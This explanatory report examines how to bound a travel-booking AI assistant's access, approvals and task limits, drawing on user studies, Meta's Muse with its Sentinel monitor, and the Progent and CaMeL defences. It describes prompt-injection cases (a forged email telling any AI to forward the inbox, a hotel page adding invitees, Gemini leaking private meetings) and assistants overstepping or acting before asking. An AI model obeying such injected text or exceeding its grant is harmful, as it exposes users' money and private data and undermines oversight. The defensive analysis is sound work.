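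If the assistant attaches the same identifier to a repeated request, the airline can recognise the repeat and return the first result instead of making a new sale. Google's calendar supports a version of this. Google says a program that chooses its own ID for an event can avoid creating a duplicate when a call fails after the calendar has already carried it out, but warns that it can't guarantee to detect two identical IDs when a program creates an event. An identifier also doesn't stop an assistant that decides to buy a second ticket, or that an attacker has told to buy one, because the assistant can pick a new identifier. The running total and the count have to deal with that case.

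### The invitation

According to Google, a program that creates an event in Google Calendar has to supply only a start and an end. If the assistant leaves out any other field, Google may fill in a default that conflicts with the user's request. The table lists the calendar half of the Lisbon request as conditions on the fields in Google's current documentation.

| Field | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
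| `attendees` | attendees − {user} = {Ana's address} | The list may include the user, if the user is both organizer and guest |
| `additionalGuests` | 0 for Ana | This number can add people to Ana's entry without naming them |
| `guestsCanInviteOthers` | Present, and false | The default is true |
| `guestsCanModify` | False or absent | The default is false |
| `start` and `end` | 2027-03-12 and 2027-03-17 | Google does not count the end date as part of the event |
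| `recurrence` | Absent | A repeating event would invite Ana again and again |
| `summary`, `description`, `location` | Only details taken from the ticket | These fields accept free text |
| `attachments` and shared properties | Absent | Both could pass other information to Ana |
| `visibility` | Private | The default depends on how each guest shares their calendar |

A condition on the end date can look sensible and still be wrong. For an all-day event that covers 12 to 16 March, `end` has to be the 17th. A program that required the 16th would reject the correct event and accept one that stops a day early. An event with clock times also needs time zones. Boston's clocks go forward on 14 March 2027, during the trip, so an assistant that used the same UTC offset for both flights would put the return flight an hour off.

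#### Who Ana's address might be

The condition on `attendees` compares addresses, but one address can belong to many people. Google's *Invite groups to calendar events* says that users can add a group by entering its address as they would any guest's, and that an event with a group can have up to 100,000 guests. If the assistant picks `ana-team@example.com` from the user's contacts, the call contains one address, as the user wanted, but everyone on Ana's team receives the calendar event for the trip.

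Some group owners hide the list of members, so the organizer can't see who received the invitation, and a user who checks the event afterwards may still miss the mistake. The guest list can also change after the assistant has finished. Google (2017) announced that Calendar would automatically invite new group members to events the group had already been invited to, so someone who joins Ana's team in February could receive an invitation without another call from the assistant. A check on the address would have to determine whether it belongs to one person, using information that isn't in the call.

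Ana can also add guests herself if the assistant leaves out `guestsCanInviteOthers`. A program that checked only the fields in the call would find one guest and no setting for further invitations, and would accept the call. Ana could then forward the invitation email to a friend. Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event* explains that the friend joins the guest list by responding and can then invite more people.

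#### Changing an event that already exists

Google accepts the same four scopes for editing a calendar event as for creating one. A task limit therefore has to distinguish the two operations itself, because a guest list that is harmless in one can be damaging in the other.

Suppose the assistant means to create a new event but instead edits an existing planning meeting with five colleagues, sending a guest list that contains only Ana. In an edit, the new list overwrites the old one, so this removes the five colleagues from the meeting. A program that checked only whether the new list contained anyone besides Ana would allow the edit.

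A good rule would let the assistant edit any event it created for this task, and would apply the whole table again to the result of each edit. Without that second check, the assistant could create an acceptable event with Ana and then add forty strangers. Letting the assistant create one event and edit none would be simpler, but it couldn't correct its own typing errors. Google also has a call that creates an event from a line of ordinary text. The program should probably refuse that call altogether, since it would have to predict how Google will turn the text into a date and a title.

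Gmail can also create an event automatically from an email, such as an airline's confirmation. Google doesn't let anyone add guests to such an event, so the assistant would need to create a second one to invite Ana. A rule against duplicate trips on the calendar would stop it from doing what the user asked.

#### What Ana receives

Ana is a permitted guest, but she isn't entitled to see everything the assistant can access. An event's description is free text, and an event can have up to 25 attachments. The assistant could paste in the full confirmation email, including the user's passport number and the code that lets anyone who has it change the booking. In the attack Miggo disclosed, Gemini put a summary of the user's private meetings into an event description. An event with Ana as its only guest could contain the same summary and still meet the condition on invitees.

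Deciding whether free text contains something private is very hard for a program. Restricting the text to a template is much easier, for example "Flight to Lisbon, departs 18:30, arrives 06:15", with times taken from the ticket. With a template, the user loses any helpful note the assistant might have added, such as one about trains from the airport.

Who can see the trip also depends on how Ana shares her calendar, because Google puts a copy of the event there and, with the default visibility, her sharing settings apply to that copy. Google notes that if her calendar is public, an event from someone with a private calendar becomes fully visible there. The user and the assistant might not know how Ana shares her calendar, but the assistant can avoid the problem by marking the event private.

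### Reading less than the assistant writes

Unlike the Lisbon request, a request to find a free hour with Ana next week requires the assistant to read something, but only the times when each person is busy. An assistant that can see only those times would learn that the user is busy on Tuesday from two to three, but not that the user is seeing an oncologist.

An assistant that sees only busy times, rather than full events, can't tell whether a busy hour is a medical appointment or a lunch that the user would happily move. It also can't see events that the user marked as available, because Google Calendar doesn't count them as busy. If the user marked a week of holiday that way, the assistant could book a meeting during it.

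Google makes it difficult to give an assistant both this narrow reading access and permission to write. All four scopes that let a program create events also let it see events on the calendars they cover. In its developer guide, Google tells developers to set the broadest of the four, `calendar`, to create an event.

Cronofy's *Free/Busy Calendar Access Mode* describes a way around this, using a connection that shows when a user is free but cannot write to the calendar. To create an event, Cronofy sends an invitation to the user's inbox, and the user accepts it. Later changes arrive the same way. The user decides whether each event goes on the calendar, though this takes some extra clicking. Ana would still need protection, because whoever sends an invitation also chooses its guests.

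### What any task limit contains

The conditions for Lisbon fit a more general form. Surapani and colleagues define an authorization envelope as a structured record that limits a task's permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and delegation depth (how many times one assistant may pass its authority on to another). Their definition doesn't include amounts or the number of uses, but they discuss both as restrictions elsewhere, and a travel purchase needs both. Adding them gives the envelope for the Lisbon request seven parts.

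| Part | Value for the Lisbon request | What the assistant could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Search for flights, buy a ticket, create an event | Cancel the user's trip in April |
| Objects | Tickets that meet the conditions above, and the user's main calendar | Buy a ticket to Lima |
| Recipients | An approved airline for the money, and Ana for the invitation | Pay a fake travel agency, or invite strangers |
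| Amounts | $700 in all | Pay $2,000 for a seat in business class |
| Number of uses | One ticket and one event | Buy two tickets at $340 |
| Expiry | When the ticket and event both exist, or after 24 hours | Book another trip in June |
| Inheritance | Another assistant may search, but may not pay or invite | Hand the user's card to a flight-search assistant |

The expiry time is hard to set. The 24 hours in the table are arbitrary, and 16 March would be a poor choice because the assistant should finish months before the trip. A limit can also end too early. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can expire halfway through a task. If the limit for Lisbon expired after the assistant had paid but before it had created the event, Ana would never get her invitation. A limit that ends with the task avoids this, but someone has to be able to tell when the task has ended. If the airline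 moves the flight in February, the user would have to give the assistant new authority to accept the change.

Inheritance matters because the user's assistant might delegate parts of a task, asking one specialist assistant to search for flights and another to deal with the calendar. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should narrow at each step, so that an assistant asked only to summarise something doesn't inherit permission to change it. They mention macaroons, a type of credential to which a program can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a permitted recipient, before passing it on. This would work only if the airline's system could process a restriction such as "to = LIS".

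A user's spending limit may not hold if the assistant copies it to more than one specialist. If two specialists each get a $700 limit, the user could pay $1,400 without either one exceeding it. To keep the total to $700, the assistant has to divide the money between them or count both specialists' spending toward a single limit.

### One call, earlier calls and other services

A program can check some of these conditions by looking at a single call. Others depend on what the assistant did earlier, or on facts that another company holds.

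| What the program has to know | Conditions in the Lisbon request |
|---|---|
| The proposed call | Airports, stops, dates, traveller's name, guest addresses, whether guests may invite others |
| Earlier calls | The running total, the number of tickets and events, whether a call is a repeat, who created the event that the assistant wants to edit |
| Facts held by another service | Bank fees, whether an address belongs to a group, whether the airline has issued the ticket |

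The conditions in the top row are the easiest to enforce. A program can check them using only the call and the list of permitted values, and it will give the same answer every time.

Conditions that depend on past actions need a record that covers every route by which the assistant can act. Suppose the assistant buys a $640 ticket from one airline and a $640 ticket from another. Each airline sees one purchase under $700. Only a party that sees both can apply the running total, such as the user's bank or a program that handles all of the assistant's calls. If the assistant can also open a browser where the user has saved a card, a program that monitors only direct calls will miss purchases made there. A single-use card would block a second payment without the airlines sharing records, but it wouldn't prevent a booking for the wrong traveller.

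The limit also has to account for earlier actions, because two permitted operations can be harmful together. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, where no rule forbids either action alone. An assistant that reads the user's medical appointments and then writes to Ana raises the same problem. The program therefore has to record what the assistant has read and, ideally, track which parts of it end up in the message. Surapani and colleagues also note that an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts may work out relationships that no single service disclosed. They count limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in the field.

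When a condition depends on facts from another service, it matters who supplies them. If the program asks the assistant for the final price, it is relying on the assistant to check itself, and a prompt injection on the seller's page could make the assistant report $640 for a ticket that costs $900. It would be safer for the program to get the price directly from the seller, or for the seller to sign it so that the assistant can't alter it, as Sharma and colleagues propose in their scheme for having services check each call against the task. A signature wouldn't stop the price from rising before the payment goes through, and Sharma and colleagues leave such cases out of their scheme as business disputes. The program could still compare the amount charged with the ceiling, if the payment system lets it refuse the charge at that point.

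Some conditions involve two services that don't communicate with each other. For example, the assistant should create the calendar event only after the airline has issued the ticket, and the dates on both should match. The calendar can't check either condition because it has no access to the ticket. If the assistant creates the event first and the flight then sells out, Ana receives an invitation to a trip that isn't happening. Buying the ticket first is better because a failure is easier to repair, since the assistant can retry the calendar call.

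### A limit bounds the loss and not the quality

Suppose the assistant finds a suitable nonstop flight for $450 and another for $699, and buys the second. The route, dates, traveller and price all meet the conditions, so the program allows the purchase. Spending $249 more than necessary would be a poor decision, but under the wording of the request it wouldn't be overreach, because the user agreed to pay up to $700.

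When the user has named an exact amount, a spending cap does not allow the assistant to pay any other amount below the cap. As Sharma and colleagues point out, if a general rule caps an assistant's payments at $500 and the user tells it to pay $100, the assistant may not pay $499. The Lisbon user gave only a maximum, so a task limit drawn from the request has to accept every price below that maximum.

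The program could add a condition that p must be close to the lowest available price. It would then need current prices from all the sellers, and these change constantly. It would also need to know which tickets the user considers equivalent, because the $450 flight might leave at five in the morning or include no luggage. If the program relied on the assistant's own search results, an attacker who could hide the $450 ticket from the assistant could also make $699 look like the lowest price to the program.

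Lowering the ceiling after a search is more practical. If the assistant reports a ticket at $450, the user could approve up to $475 for that flight, which would cut the most the user could overpay from $250 to $25. But the assistant would have to ask again if the price rose to $480, even though the user would gladly have paid it. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging such restrictions partly by how often they block legitimate actions and how much work they create for the user, as well as by how many attacks they stop.

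The $700 total limits only what the user pays for this trip. A ticket for the wrong day could make the user miss a wedding, and no price limit accounts for that harm. Sending private details in an invitation costs nothing, and cancelling the event won't make them private again once Ana has read them.

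## The case for broad access with approval of important actions

Several makers of assistants let the assistant read and search widely but require approval for some actions, which means the assistant stops and the user accepts or refuses what it proposes. This approach relies on the user's judgment. A user will probably notice a wrong date on a booking screen, and will know about the wedding that no price limit takes into account. In the Lisbon case, the assistant could look through the calendar, the inbox and the airline account, but would have to ask before paying for the ticket or inviting Ana.

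The main argument for broad access is that nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. The Lisbon request gives a route, dates, a price and a guest. A good booking also depends on how the user's name appears in the passport, whether they are bringing a suitcase, which airline holds their miles and how early the first meeting starts on the 17th. Some of these facts are in old emails or the calendar, and many matter only once the assistant finds a particular flight. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* quotes Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, who tells users to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". Shah has an obvious interest in users doing this, but an assistant that can't see the calendar for the 17th can't avoid a flight that lands too late the night before.

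Narrow grants also take more of the user's time. Someone who granted access piece by piece would have to approve the calendar, then the airline account, then the frequent-flyer number, and start again if the airline moved the flight. According to the travel magazine Afar, travellers who have had luck with flight assistants appreciate tools that keep watching a route after booking and alert them when the fare drops, so they can cancel and rebook. An assistant that lost access after the purchase couldn't do this.

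Finally, a person can make a better decision about a particular action than a general rule would produce. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would get in the way of a user who books through a specialist agency, and it would be too loose for a user who never wants to share those details. Either user could make the right choice if the assistant asked before sending them.

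People who have experienced a failure seem to lean towards supervision too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 365 responses about what people would do after delegating a task that went wrong. Participants who had experienced such a failure leaned towards clearer instructions and more checking by hand, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest changing the assistant's permissions. These were intentions, so they don't show that checking works.

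### How much approval travellers want

Some travellers would not even require approval. Case's *Travellers hand wallets to AI* reports that one in three would let an AI agent spend up to $1,000 without approving each purchase, as would 41% of solo travellers. The Lisbon ticket costs less than that. The figures come from a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 consumers in 11 countries, which Mastercard commissioned and conducted with The Harris Poll. Mastercard stands to gain from such purchases. It recently took part in a live flight booking by an AI agent, in which the customer approved the fare before payment.

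Afar cites a much lower figure from the travel research firm Skift, which found that 2% of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket for them. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and "up to $1,000" may have made respondents think of hotels and museum tickets as well as flights. Both surveys recorded only what people said they would do. Even on Mastercard's figure, two thirds of travellers did not want to hand over up to $1,000 on those terms.

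### How Muse combines access and approval

Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States in September 2026 and later in the UK. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud and uses a browser that the user can watch. The user connects email, a calendar and other services, and Muse can keep working on a task after the user closes the app.

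A program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine. According to Meta, the system keeps Sentinel apart from Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Sentinel also checks the information Muse sends out against the permissions the user has granted.

For the Lisbon request, Muse could search for flights without interrupting the user. If it had to sign in to the airline's website, it could use a stored password that its language model can't read. It would then need the user's approval to buy the ticket, because Meta requires approval for every purchase. It would normally also ask before sending anything to Ana, but the user can let it take actions other than purchases without asking and choose how long that permission lasts.

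How long a permission lasts matters a great deal. A month-long permission to send invitations would cover Ana's invitation, but it might also cover forty others. Meta says that each approval covers only what the user approved, and Axios reports that a permission can apply to one task, service, transaction or period. Muse therefore lets the user choose something close to a task limit.

The user can also let Muse read email without letting it send any. Muse ignores one-time login codes and password-reset links in a connected inbox, unlike Instinct, which can enter emailed codes itself.

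### Controls outside the model and instructions to it

An approval limits an assistant only if the assistant can't act without it. A separate program can ensure this by holding each request until the user presses a button. A weaker way is to tell the language model to ask first. The model usually will, but it may forget, misread the situation or follow an injected instruction to act without asking. Yue, the Meta researcher who lost control of the OpenClaw assistant in her inbox, had told it to "confirm before acting". In AuthorizationBench, when an assistant both took unauthorized actions and asked the user a question, its first question usually came after its first unauthorized action.

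Meta's descriptions of Muse suggest the following division.

| Safeguard | Does it hold if the model ignores its instructions? |
|---|---|
| Sentinel checks all outgoing traffic | Yes, as Meta describes it |
| The model can't read stored passwords or card numbers | Yes |
| The user approves every purchase | Yes, provided Sentinel recognises the request as a purchase |
| Muse can read email but not send it | Yes, provided Sentinel recognises every way of sending |
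| Muse ignores login codes and reset links | Only if a program removes them before the model reads the email |
| Muse reviews email for important news but doesn't download the whole inbox unless asked | Only if a program limits how much it can fetch |

The third row is harder than it looks because, if the user has saved a card in the airline account, the purchase may be a click on a button marked "Continue", and Sentinel has to work out that this click costs $640. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, so it may itself depend on a language model. Michael and Roesner distinguish such AI reviewers from deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time, and warn that attackers can adapt to an AI reviewer. Engadget quotes Meta as saying that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though the company expects fewer of them and less damage.

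### What other assistants ask about

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic draw the line in different places.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists three settings that a user may see for a connected app. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. With "Allow read actions", it reads freely and asks before making changes. With "Allow low-risk actions", it approves low-risk actions itself and may ask for confirmation of higher-risk ones or refuse them. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT in May and June 2026, it asked about every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance.

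ChatGPT's agent mode works through a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a watch mode, which requires the user to supervise the assistant on certain sites. OpenAI adds that these measures don't eliminate all risks.

Google said in 2025 that it had added confirmations to Gemini for sensitive actions. In November 2026 a writer for Afar asked the Gemini agent for a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún, with specific dates and bag rules. Gemini clicked through dozens of screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 JetBlue ticket. It stopped to get the traveller's details, and again to ask whether to buy the ticket. Muse took three minutes to find a fare that was $138 cheaper, then asked whether the writer was ready to book.

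One search by one writer can't establish which assistant is better. Most of the 21 minutes was spent clicking, so the trial also gives little evidence of how much time approval adds. It does show that an assistant that stops for details can't finish the job in the background while the user does something else.

Anthropic is moving away from asking users to approve each action. It announced in an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another approach when an action is blocked. Anthropic's evidence for the change comes from Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, and much of it concerns how poorly people review approval prompts.

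### Whether people catch overreach when an assistant asks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval on tasks much like the Lisbon request. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach.

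Yan compared three arrangements. One group approved or refused every action. The second decided only on the actions that an AI reviewer passed to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when prompted.

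| Overreach action | Asked about everything | Asked after AI review | Asked under own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
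| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A person who is offered $12 travel insurance and wants it authorizes the purchase by saying yes, even though it wasn't part of the original task. The phone call to the airport, which almost everyone allowed, was probably a similar case. Participants also had less reason to be careful because the money and messages were imaginary. But even excluding the phone call, people who saw every action approved about a third of the overreach, including access to private messages.

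The third column is relevant to Muse's standing permissions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. People who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the column leaves out some of the most cautious answers, but that can't explain the whole difference. Only four of the 35 participants chose something other than "ask" for spending, and if all four had refused the insurance, the approval rate would still have been 54%. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. They still reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did.

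Eighteen prompts are not many, and people who use an assistant all day may see far more. The best figures on how people respond to frequent prompts come from Anthropic, although they concern programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. High approval rates don't prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them.

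Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the right answer was known. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop reading them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

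Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. A command to delete files is also harder for many people to understand than "Pay $640". In an earlier post, Anthropic reported that the automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. It called the reviewer arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people continue to do so.

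*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. Meta's executives told Axios that constant requests could lead people to approve by reflex, which is why Muse lets some lower-risk tasks proceed without approval.

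Someone then has to decide which actions are low-risk. In the attack that Miggo disclosed, Gemini leaked private meetings by creating an event on the user's own calendar, an action that might seem low-risk.

### Fewer approvals, earlier in the task

People do push back on some requests for approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives users something substantial to object to before the assistant has done anything. For the Lisbon trip, the assistant might propose to search three airlines, buy one nonstop ticket and send one invitation, and the user could remove an airline before the search began.

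In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants who supervised assistants on live websites. The strategies differed in how the user and the assistant divided the work and in how closely the user stayed involved. Assistants took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once a problematic action was visible did not improve as much. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

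Interviews and comments from the participants suggested this was because people stepped in when they could tell that a decision was needed. Someone who approved a good plan for Lisbon could still miss the assistant putting the wrong name on the ticket. Approving a plan is therefore a useful addition to approving the purchase but a poor replacement for it.

### What the screen for the Lisbon ticket must show

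A prompt that reads "Muse wants to buy a flight. Allow?" gives the user none of the details needed to judge the purchase. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the contents of an approval screen matter. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of screen and had each person judge six safe and six unsafe actions.

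| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the original request and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

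Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contained the same facts. The adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so it could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

Hossain and colleagues designed the fourth screen to repeat the user's own words, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and link each claim to evidence. Here is how these four principles might apply to Lisbon.

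| Principle | Buying the ticket | Inviting Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "Nonstop", "12 to 16 March", "no more than $700 in all" | "Ana as the only invitee" |
| The exact action | Airline, traveller's name, airports, local times, stops, refund terms and a charge of $640 | Ana's full address, the event's dates and text, and whether she can invite others |
| The combined effect | With one checked suitcase, the trip costs $710, and the assistant has bought nothing else for it | Ana will see the flight times and a note copied from a private meeting |
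| The evidence | Links to the airline's price and bag fee, with any missing figure marked as missing | A link to the meeting, and a warning if the address might belong to a group |

The assistant shouldn't write this screen itself, because an injection could make it misstate the price. Hossain and colleagues take the details from a separate monitor that records the assistant's actual calls and ignores the assistant's description of them. In Muse, Sentinel would be the natural choice for this. The approval should apply only to the details on the screen, so that the user must decide again if the price or the payee changes after the button appears.

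Reading that much for each of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes, at 33 seconds per action. Yan's participants who decided on every action spent an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. Half a minute is reasonable for a single $640 purchase, but few people would spend that long on every calendar edit.

A better screen can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that helped people find an assistant's errors faster but increased their false confidence, as Hossain and colleagues point out. And a screen can't show an option the assistant never found. The Afar writer could have checked every detail of Gemini's $767 ticket and approved it without learning that another fare cost $629.

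### What the assistant has read before it asks

The user approves a purchase at the end of the task. By then the assistant may have read months of email to find a frequent-flyer number, and refusing the ticket can't undo that. Muse checks a connected inbox for anything important without being asked, so the reading may start before the user has even thought of a trip. ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" setting likewise lets it read without asking for approval, even though reading is when private information and text written by strangers first reach the model.

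An injection in one of those emails can then do harm without a purchase. For example, it could make the assistant leak an itinerary by opening a web address that contains it, while appearing only to search for flights. In Muse, that request would have to pass Sentinel's check of outgoing information. Protection would depend on that check, since the user would see a purchase screen only later, if at all.

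What an assistant has read earlier can also make a later approval request misleading. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Injected text leads the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

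Their monitor is meant to catch this by tracking which sources went into each file or message. In tests, it detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), and the user would have had no warning of the other 13. The screen also worked less well when the connection ran through several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the consequence or the plain log.

An assistant could ask permission before it reads something, as Yan's did with bank transactions and private messages, but about a third of the people who decided on every action approved all of them. For the flight to Lisbon, the user could instead type in the frequent-flyer number and leave the inbox disconnected. That takes a minute, but the assistant would miss any other useful email, such as a notice from the airline about a change to the March timetable.

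## The case for limits enforced by software around the assistant

People who approve actions one at a time tend to read them less carefully as the prompts pile up, whereas a program can apply the same check every time. Under this approach, the assistant keeps its broad calendar token and its airline login but can't use either directly. Every action goes first to a separate program that holds the limits for the current task and either forwards the action or refuses it. The token would still permit an event with forty strangers, but if that fell outside the task's limits, the program would refuse the request before it reached Google.

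The best argument for this arrangement is that the airline and the calendar don't have to change anything. The check happens before a call reaches them, so Google's scopes can stay as broad as they are. Surapani and colleagues add that a request may involve four separate parties: the model that picks the action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A credential granted at the start can't show whether a later action is right, so they would check each action when the assistant tries to take it.

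Muse's Sentinel enforces limits from outside the assistant in a commercial product. Two research designs, Progent and CaMeL, show in more detail how this kind of enforcement can work.

### Progent: written rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an assistant and its tools. A tool is a function the assistant can call, such as one that creates an event, and its arguments are the details, such as dates and guests. The program checks the tool's name and arguments against a list of rules without using a language model.

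Rules for the Lisbon request might look like this. The calendar fields are Google's, and the flight tools are invented.

```
allow search_flights when { true }

allow buy_ticket when {
  from == "BOS" and to == "LIS" and stops == 0 and
  depart_date == "2027-03-12" and return_date == "2027-03-16" and
  traveller == "the user's full name" and total_usd <= 700
}

allow create_event when {
  attendees.length == 1 and attendees[0] == "ana@example.com" and
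  guestsCanInviteOthers == false and
  start == "2027-03-12" and end == "2027-03-17"
}
```

Suppose injected text on a hotel page leads the assistant to invite a stranger as well as Ana.

1. The assistant calls `create_event` with two addresses.
2. Progent finds the rules for that tool. Rules can also forbid calls, and those would take effect first, but this list has none.
3. Progent puts the call's values into the conditions. The guest list has two entries, so the condition on its length is false.
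4. No other rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it. The same default stops the assistant from cancelling the trip in April, because no rule mentions cancelling.
5. Progent returns an error that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, and the assistant can try again with Ana alone.

The rules can only test what is in the call. If the airline's tool takes an offer number instead of a route and a price, there is no `total_usd` to compare, and another program has to look up the offer first. The rules also don't track earlier calls, so they would allow a second $640 ticket. Deleting the `buy_ticket` rule after the first purchase would prevent that. Progent can change its rules during a task, but its design doesn't guarantee that it would make this change.

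A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the assistant reads anything from outside. The Lisbon request names Ana but doesn't include her address, so the first rule might accept any single address. Once the assistant has looked up her address, the model can propose a rule that accepts only that address.

Progent compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The new rules are a narrowing if they allow no call that the old rules blocked, and Progent applies them automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from the user or from a setting chosen beforehand. An injection that causes the model to add a rule for sending email would therefore produce a request for approval. This check is part of the revised design. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical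 Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises an earlier version because hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules.

However, the solver compares how much two sets of rules allow and can't check whether either is correct. A forged email might give a false address for Ana. A rule that accepts only that address allows fewer calls than one that accepts any address, so Progent would count it as a narrowing and apply it, and the attacker would get the invitation. The user could prevent this by typing Ana's address into the request.

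### CaMeL: a plan made before the assistant reads anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks where an address came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but no emails, web pages or search results, and writes the whole task as a short program. The second model reads outside text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the planner's program and makes the tool calls.

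If the user hasn't given Ana's address, the calendar plan might contain these lines, modeled on a sample plan in *CaMeLoT*.

```
emails  = search_emails("Ana")
address = ask_reader("Extract Ana's address from:", emails)
create_event("Flight to Lisbon", "2027-03-12", "2027-03-17", [address])
```

Suppose a stranger has sent an email containing a false address for Ana and an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the inbox there.

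1. The planner has already written the program, and it has no line for forwarding mail. The email can't add one.
2. The second model reads the email and may well believe it. In that case it returns the attacker's address.
3. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its source and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their tags, so the address still counts as text from an email after the program copies it.
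4. Before it creates the event, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that sees the call, its arguments and their tags. A policy that accepts invitees only from the user's own words would refuse the call.

Nobody has to notice that the address is false. But the same policy would refuse Ana's real address if it came from the inbox, and the user would have to confirm it or type it in. The refusal could also come too late, after an earlier line of the plan has bought the ticket. Nikolaou and colleagues deal with this timing problem by checking the plan before any tool runs. If any path through the plan breaks a policy, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again, perhaps with a plan that starts by asking the user for Ana's address.

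The fourth step, the policy, is optional. Without it, the injected email still can't make CaMeL forward the inbox, but it can get the attacker added to the guest list.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. In each test case, an attacker has planted instructions in something the assistant reads. The tasks cover four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel, and a workspace with email, calendars and files.

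Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the assistant and the model that wrote the rules. The assistant completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, and far fewer attacks succeeded.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Progent, with the first rules fixed for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Progent, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Progent, with a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

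Automatic approval did better than fixed rules because the updates also narrowed the rules as the assistant learned more. The zero in the last row comes from assuming that the reviewer knows which permissions are dangerous, and the people in Yan's study were not that careful.

Shi and colleagues also left out two of the travel attacks, which steer the assistant towards a different but legitimate hotel. They consider such attacks outside Progent's purpose, since the booking stays within what the task requires. Someone who uses an assistant to book travel might still worry about an attacker influencing which hotel it books.

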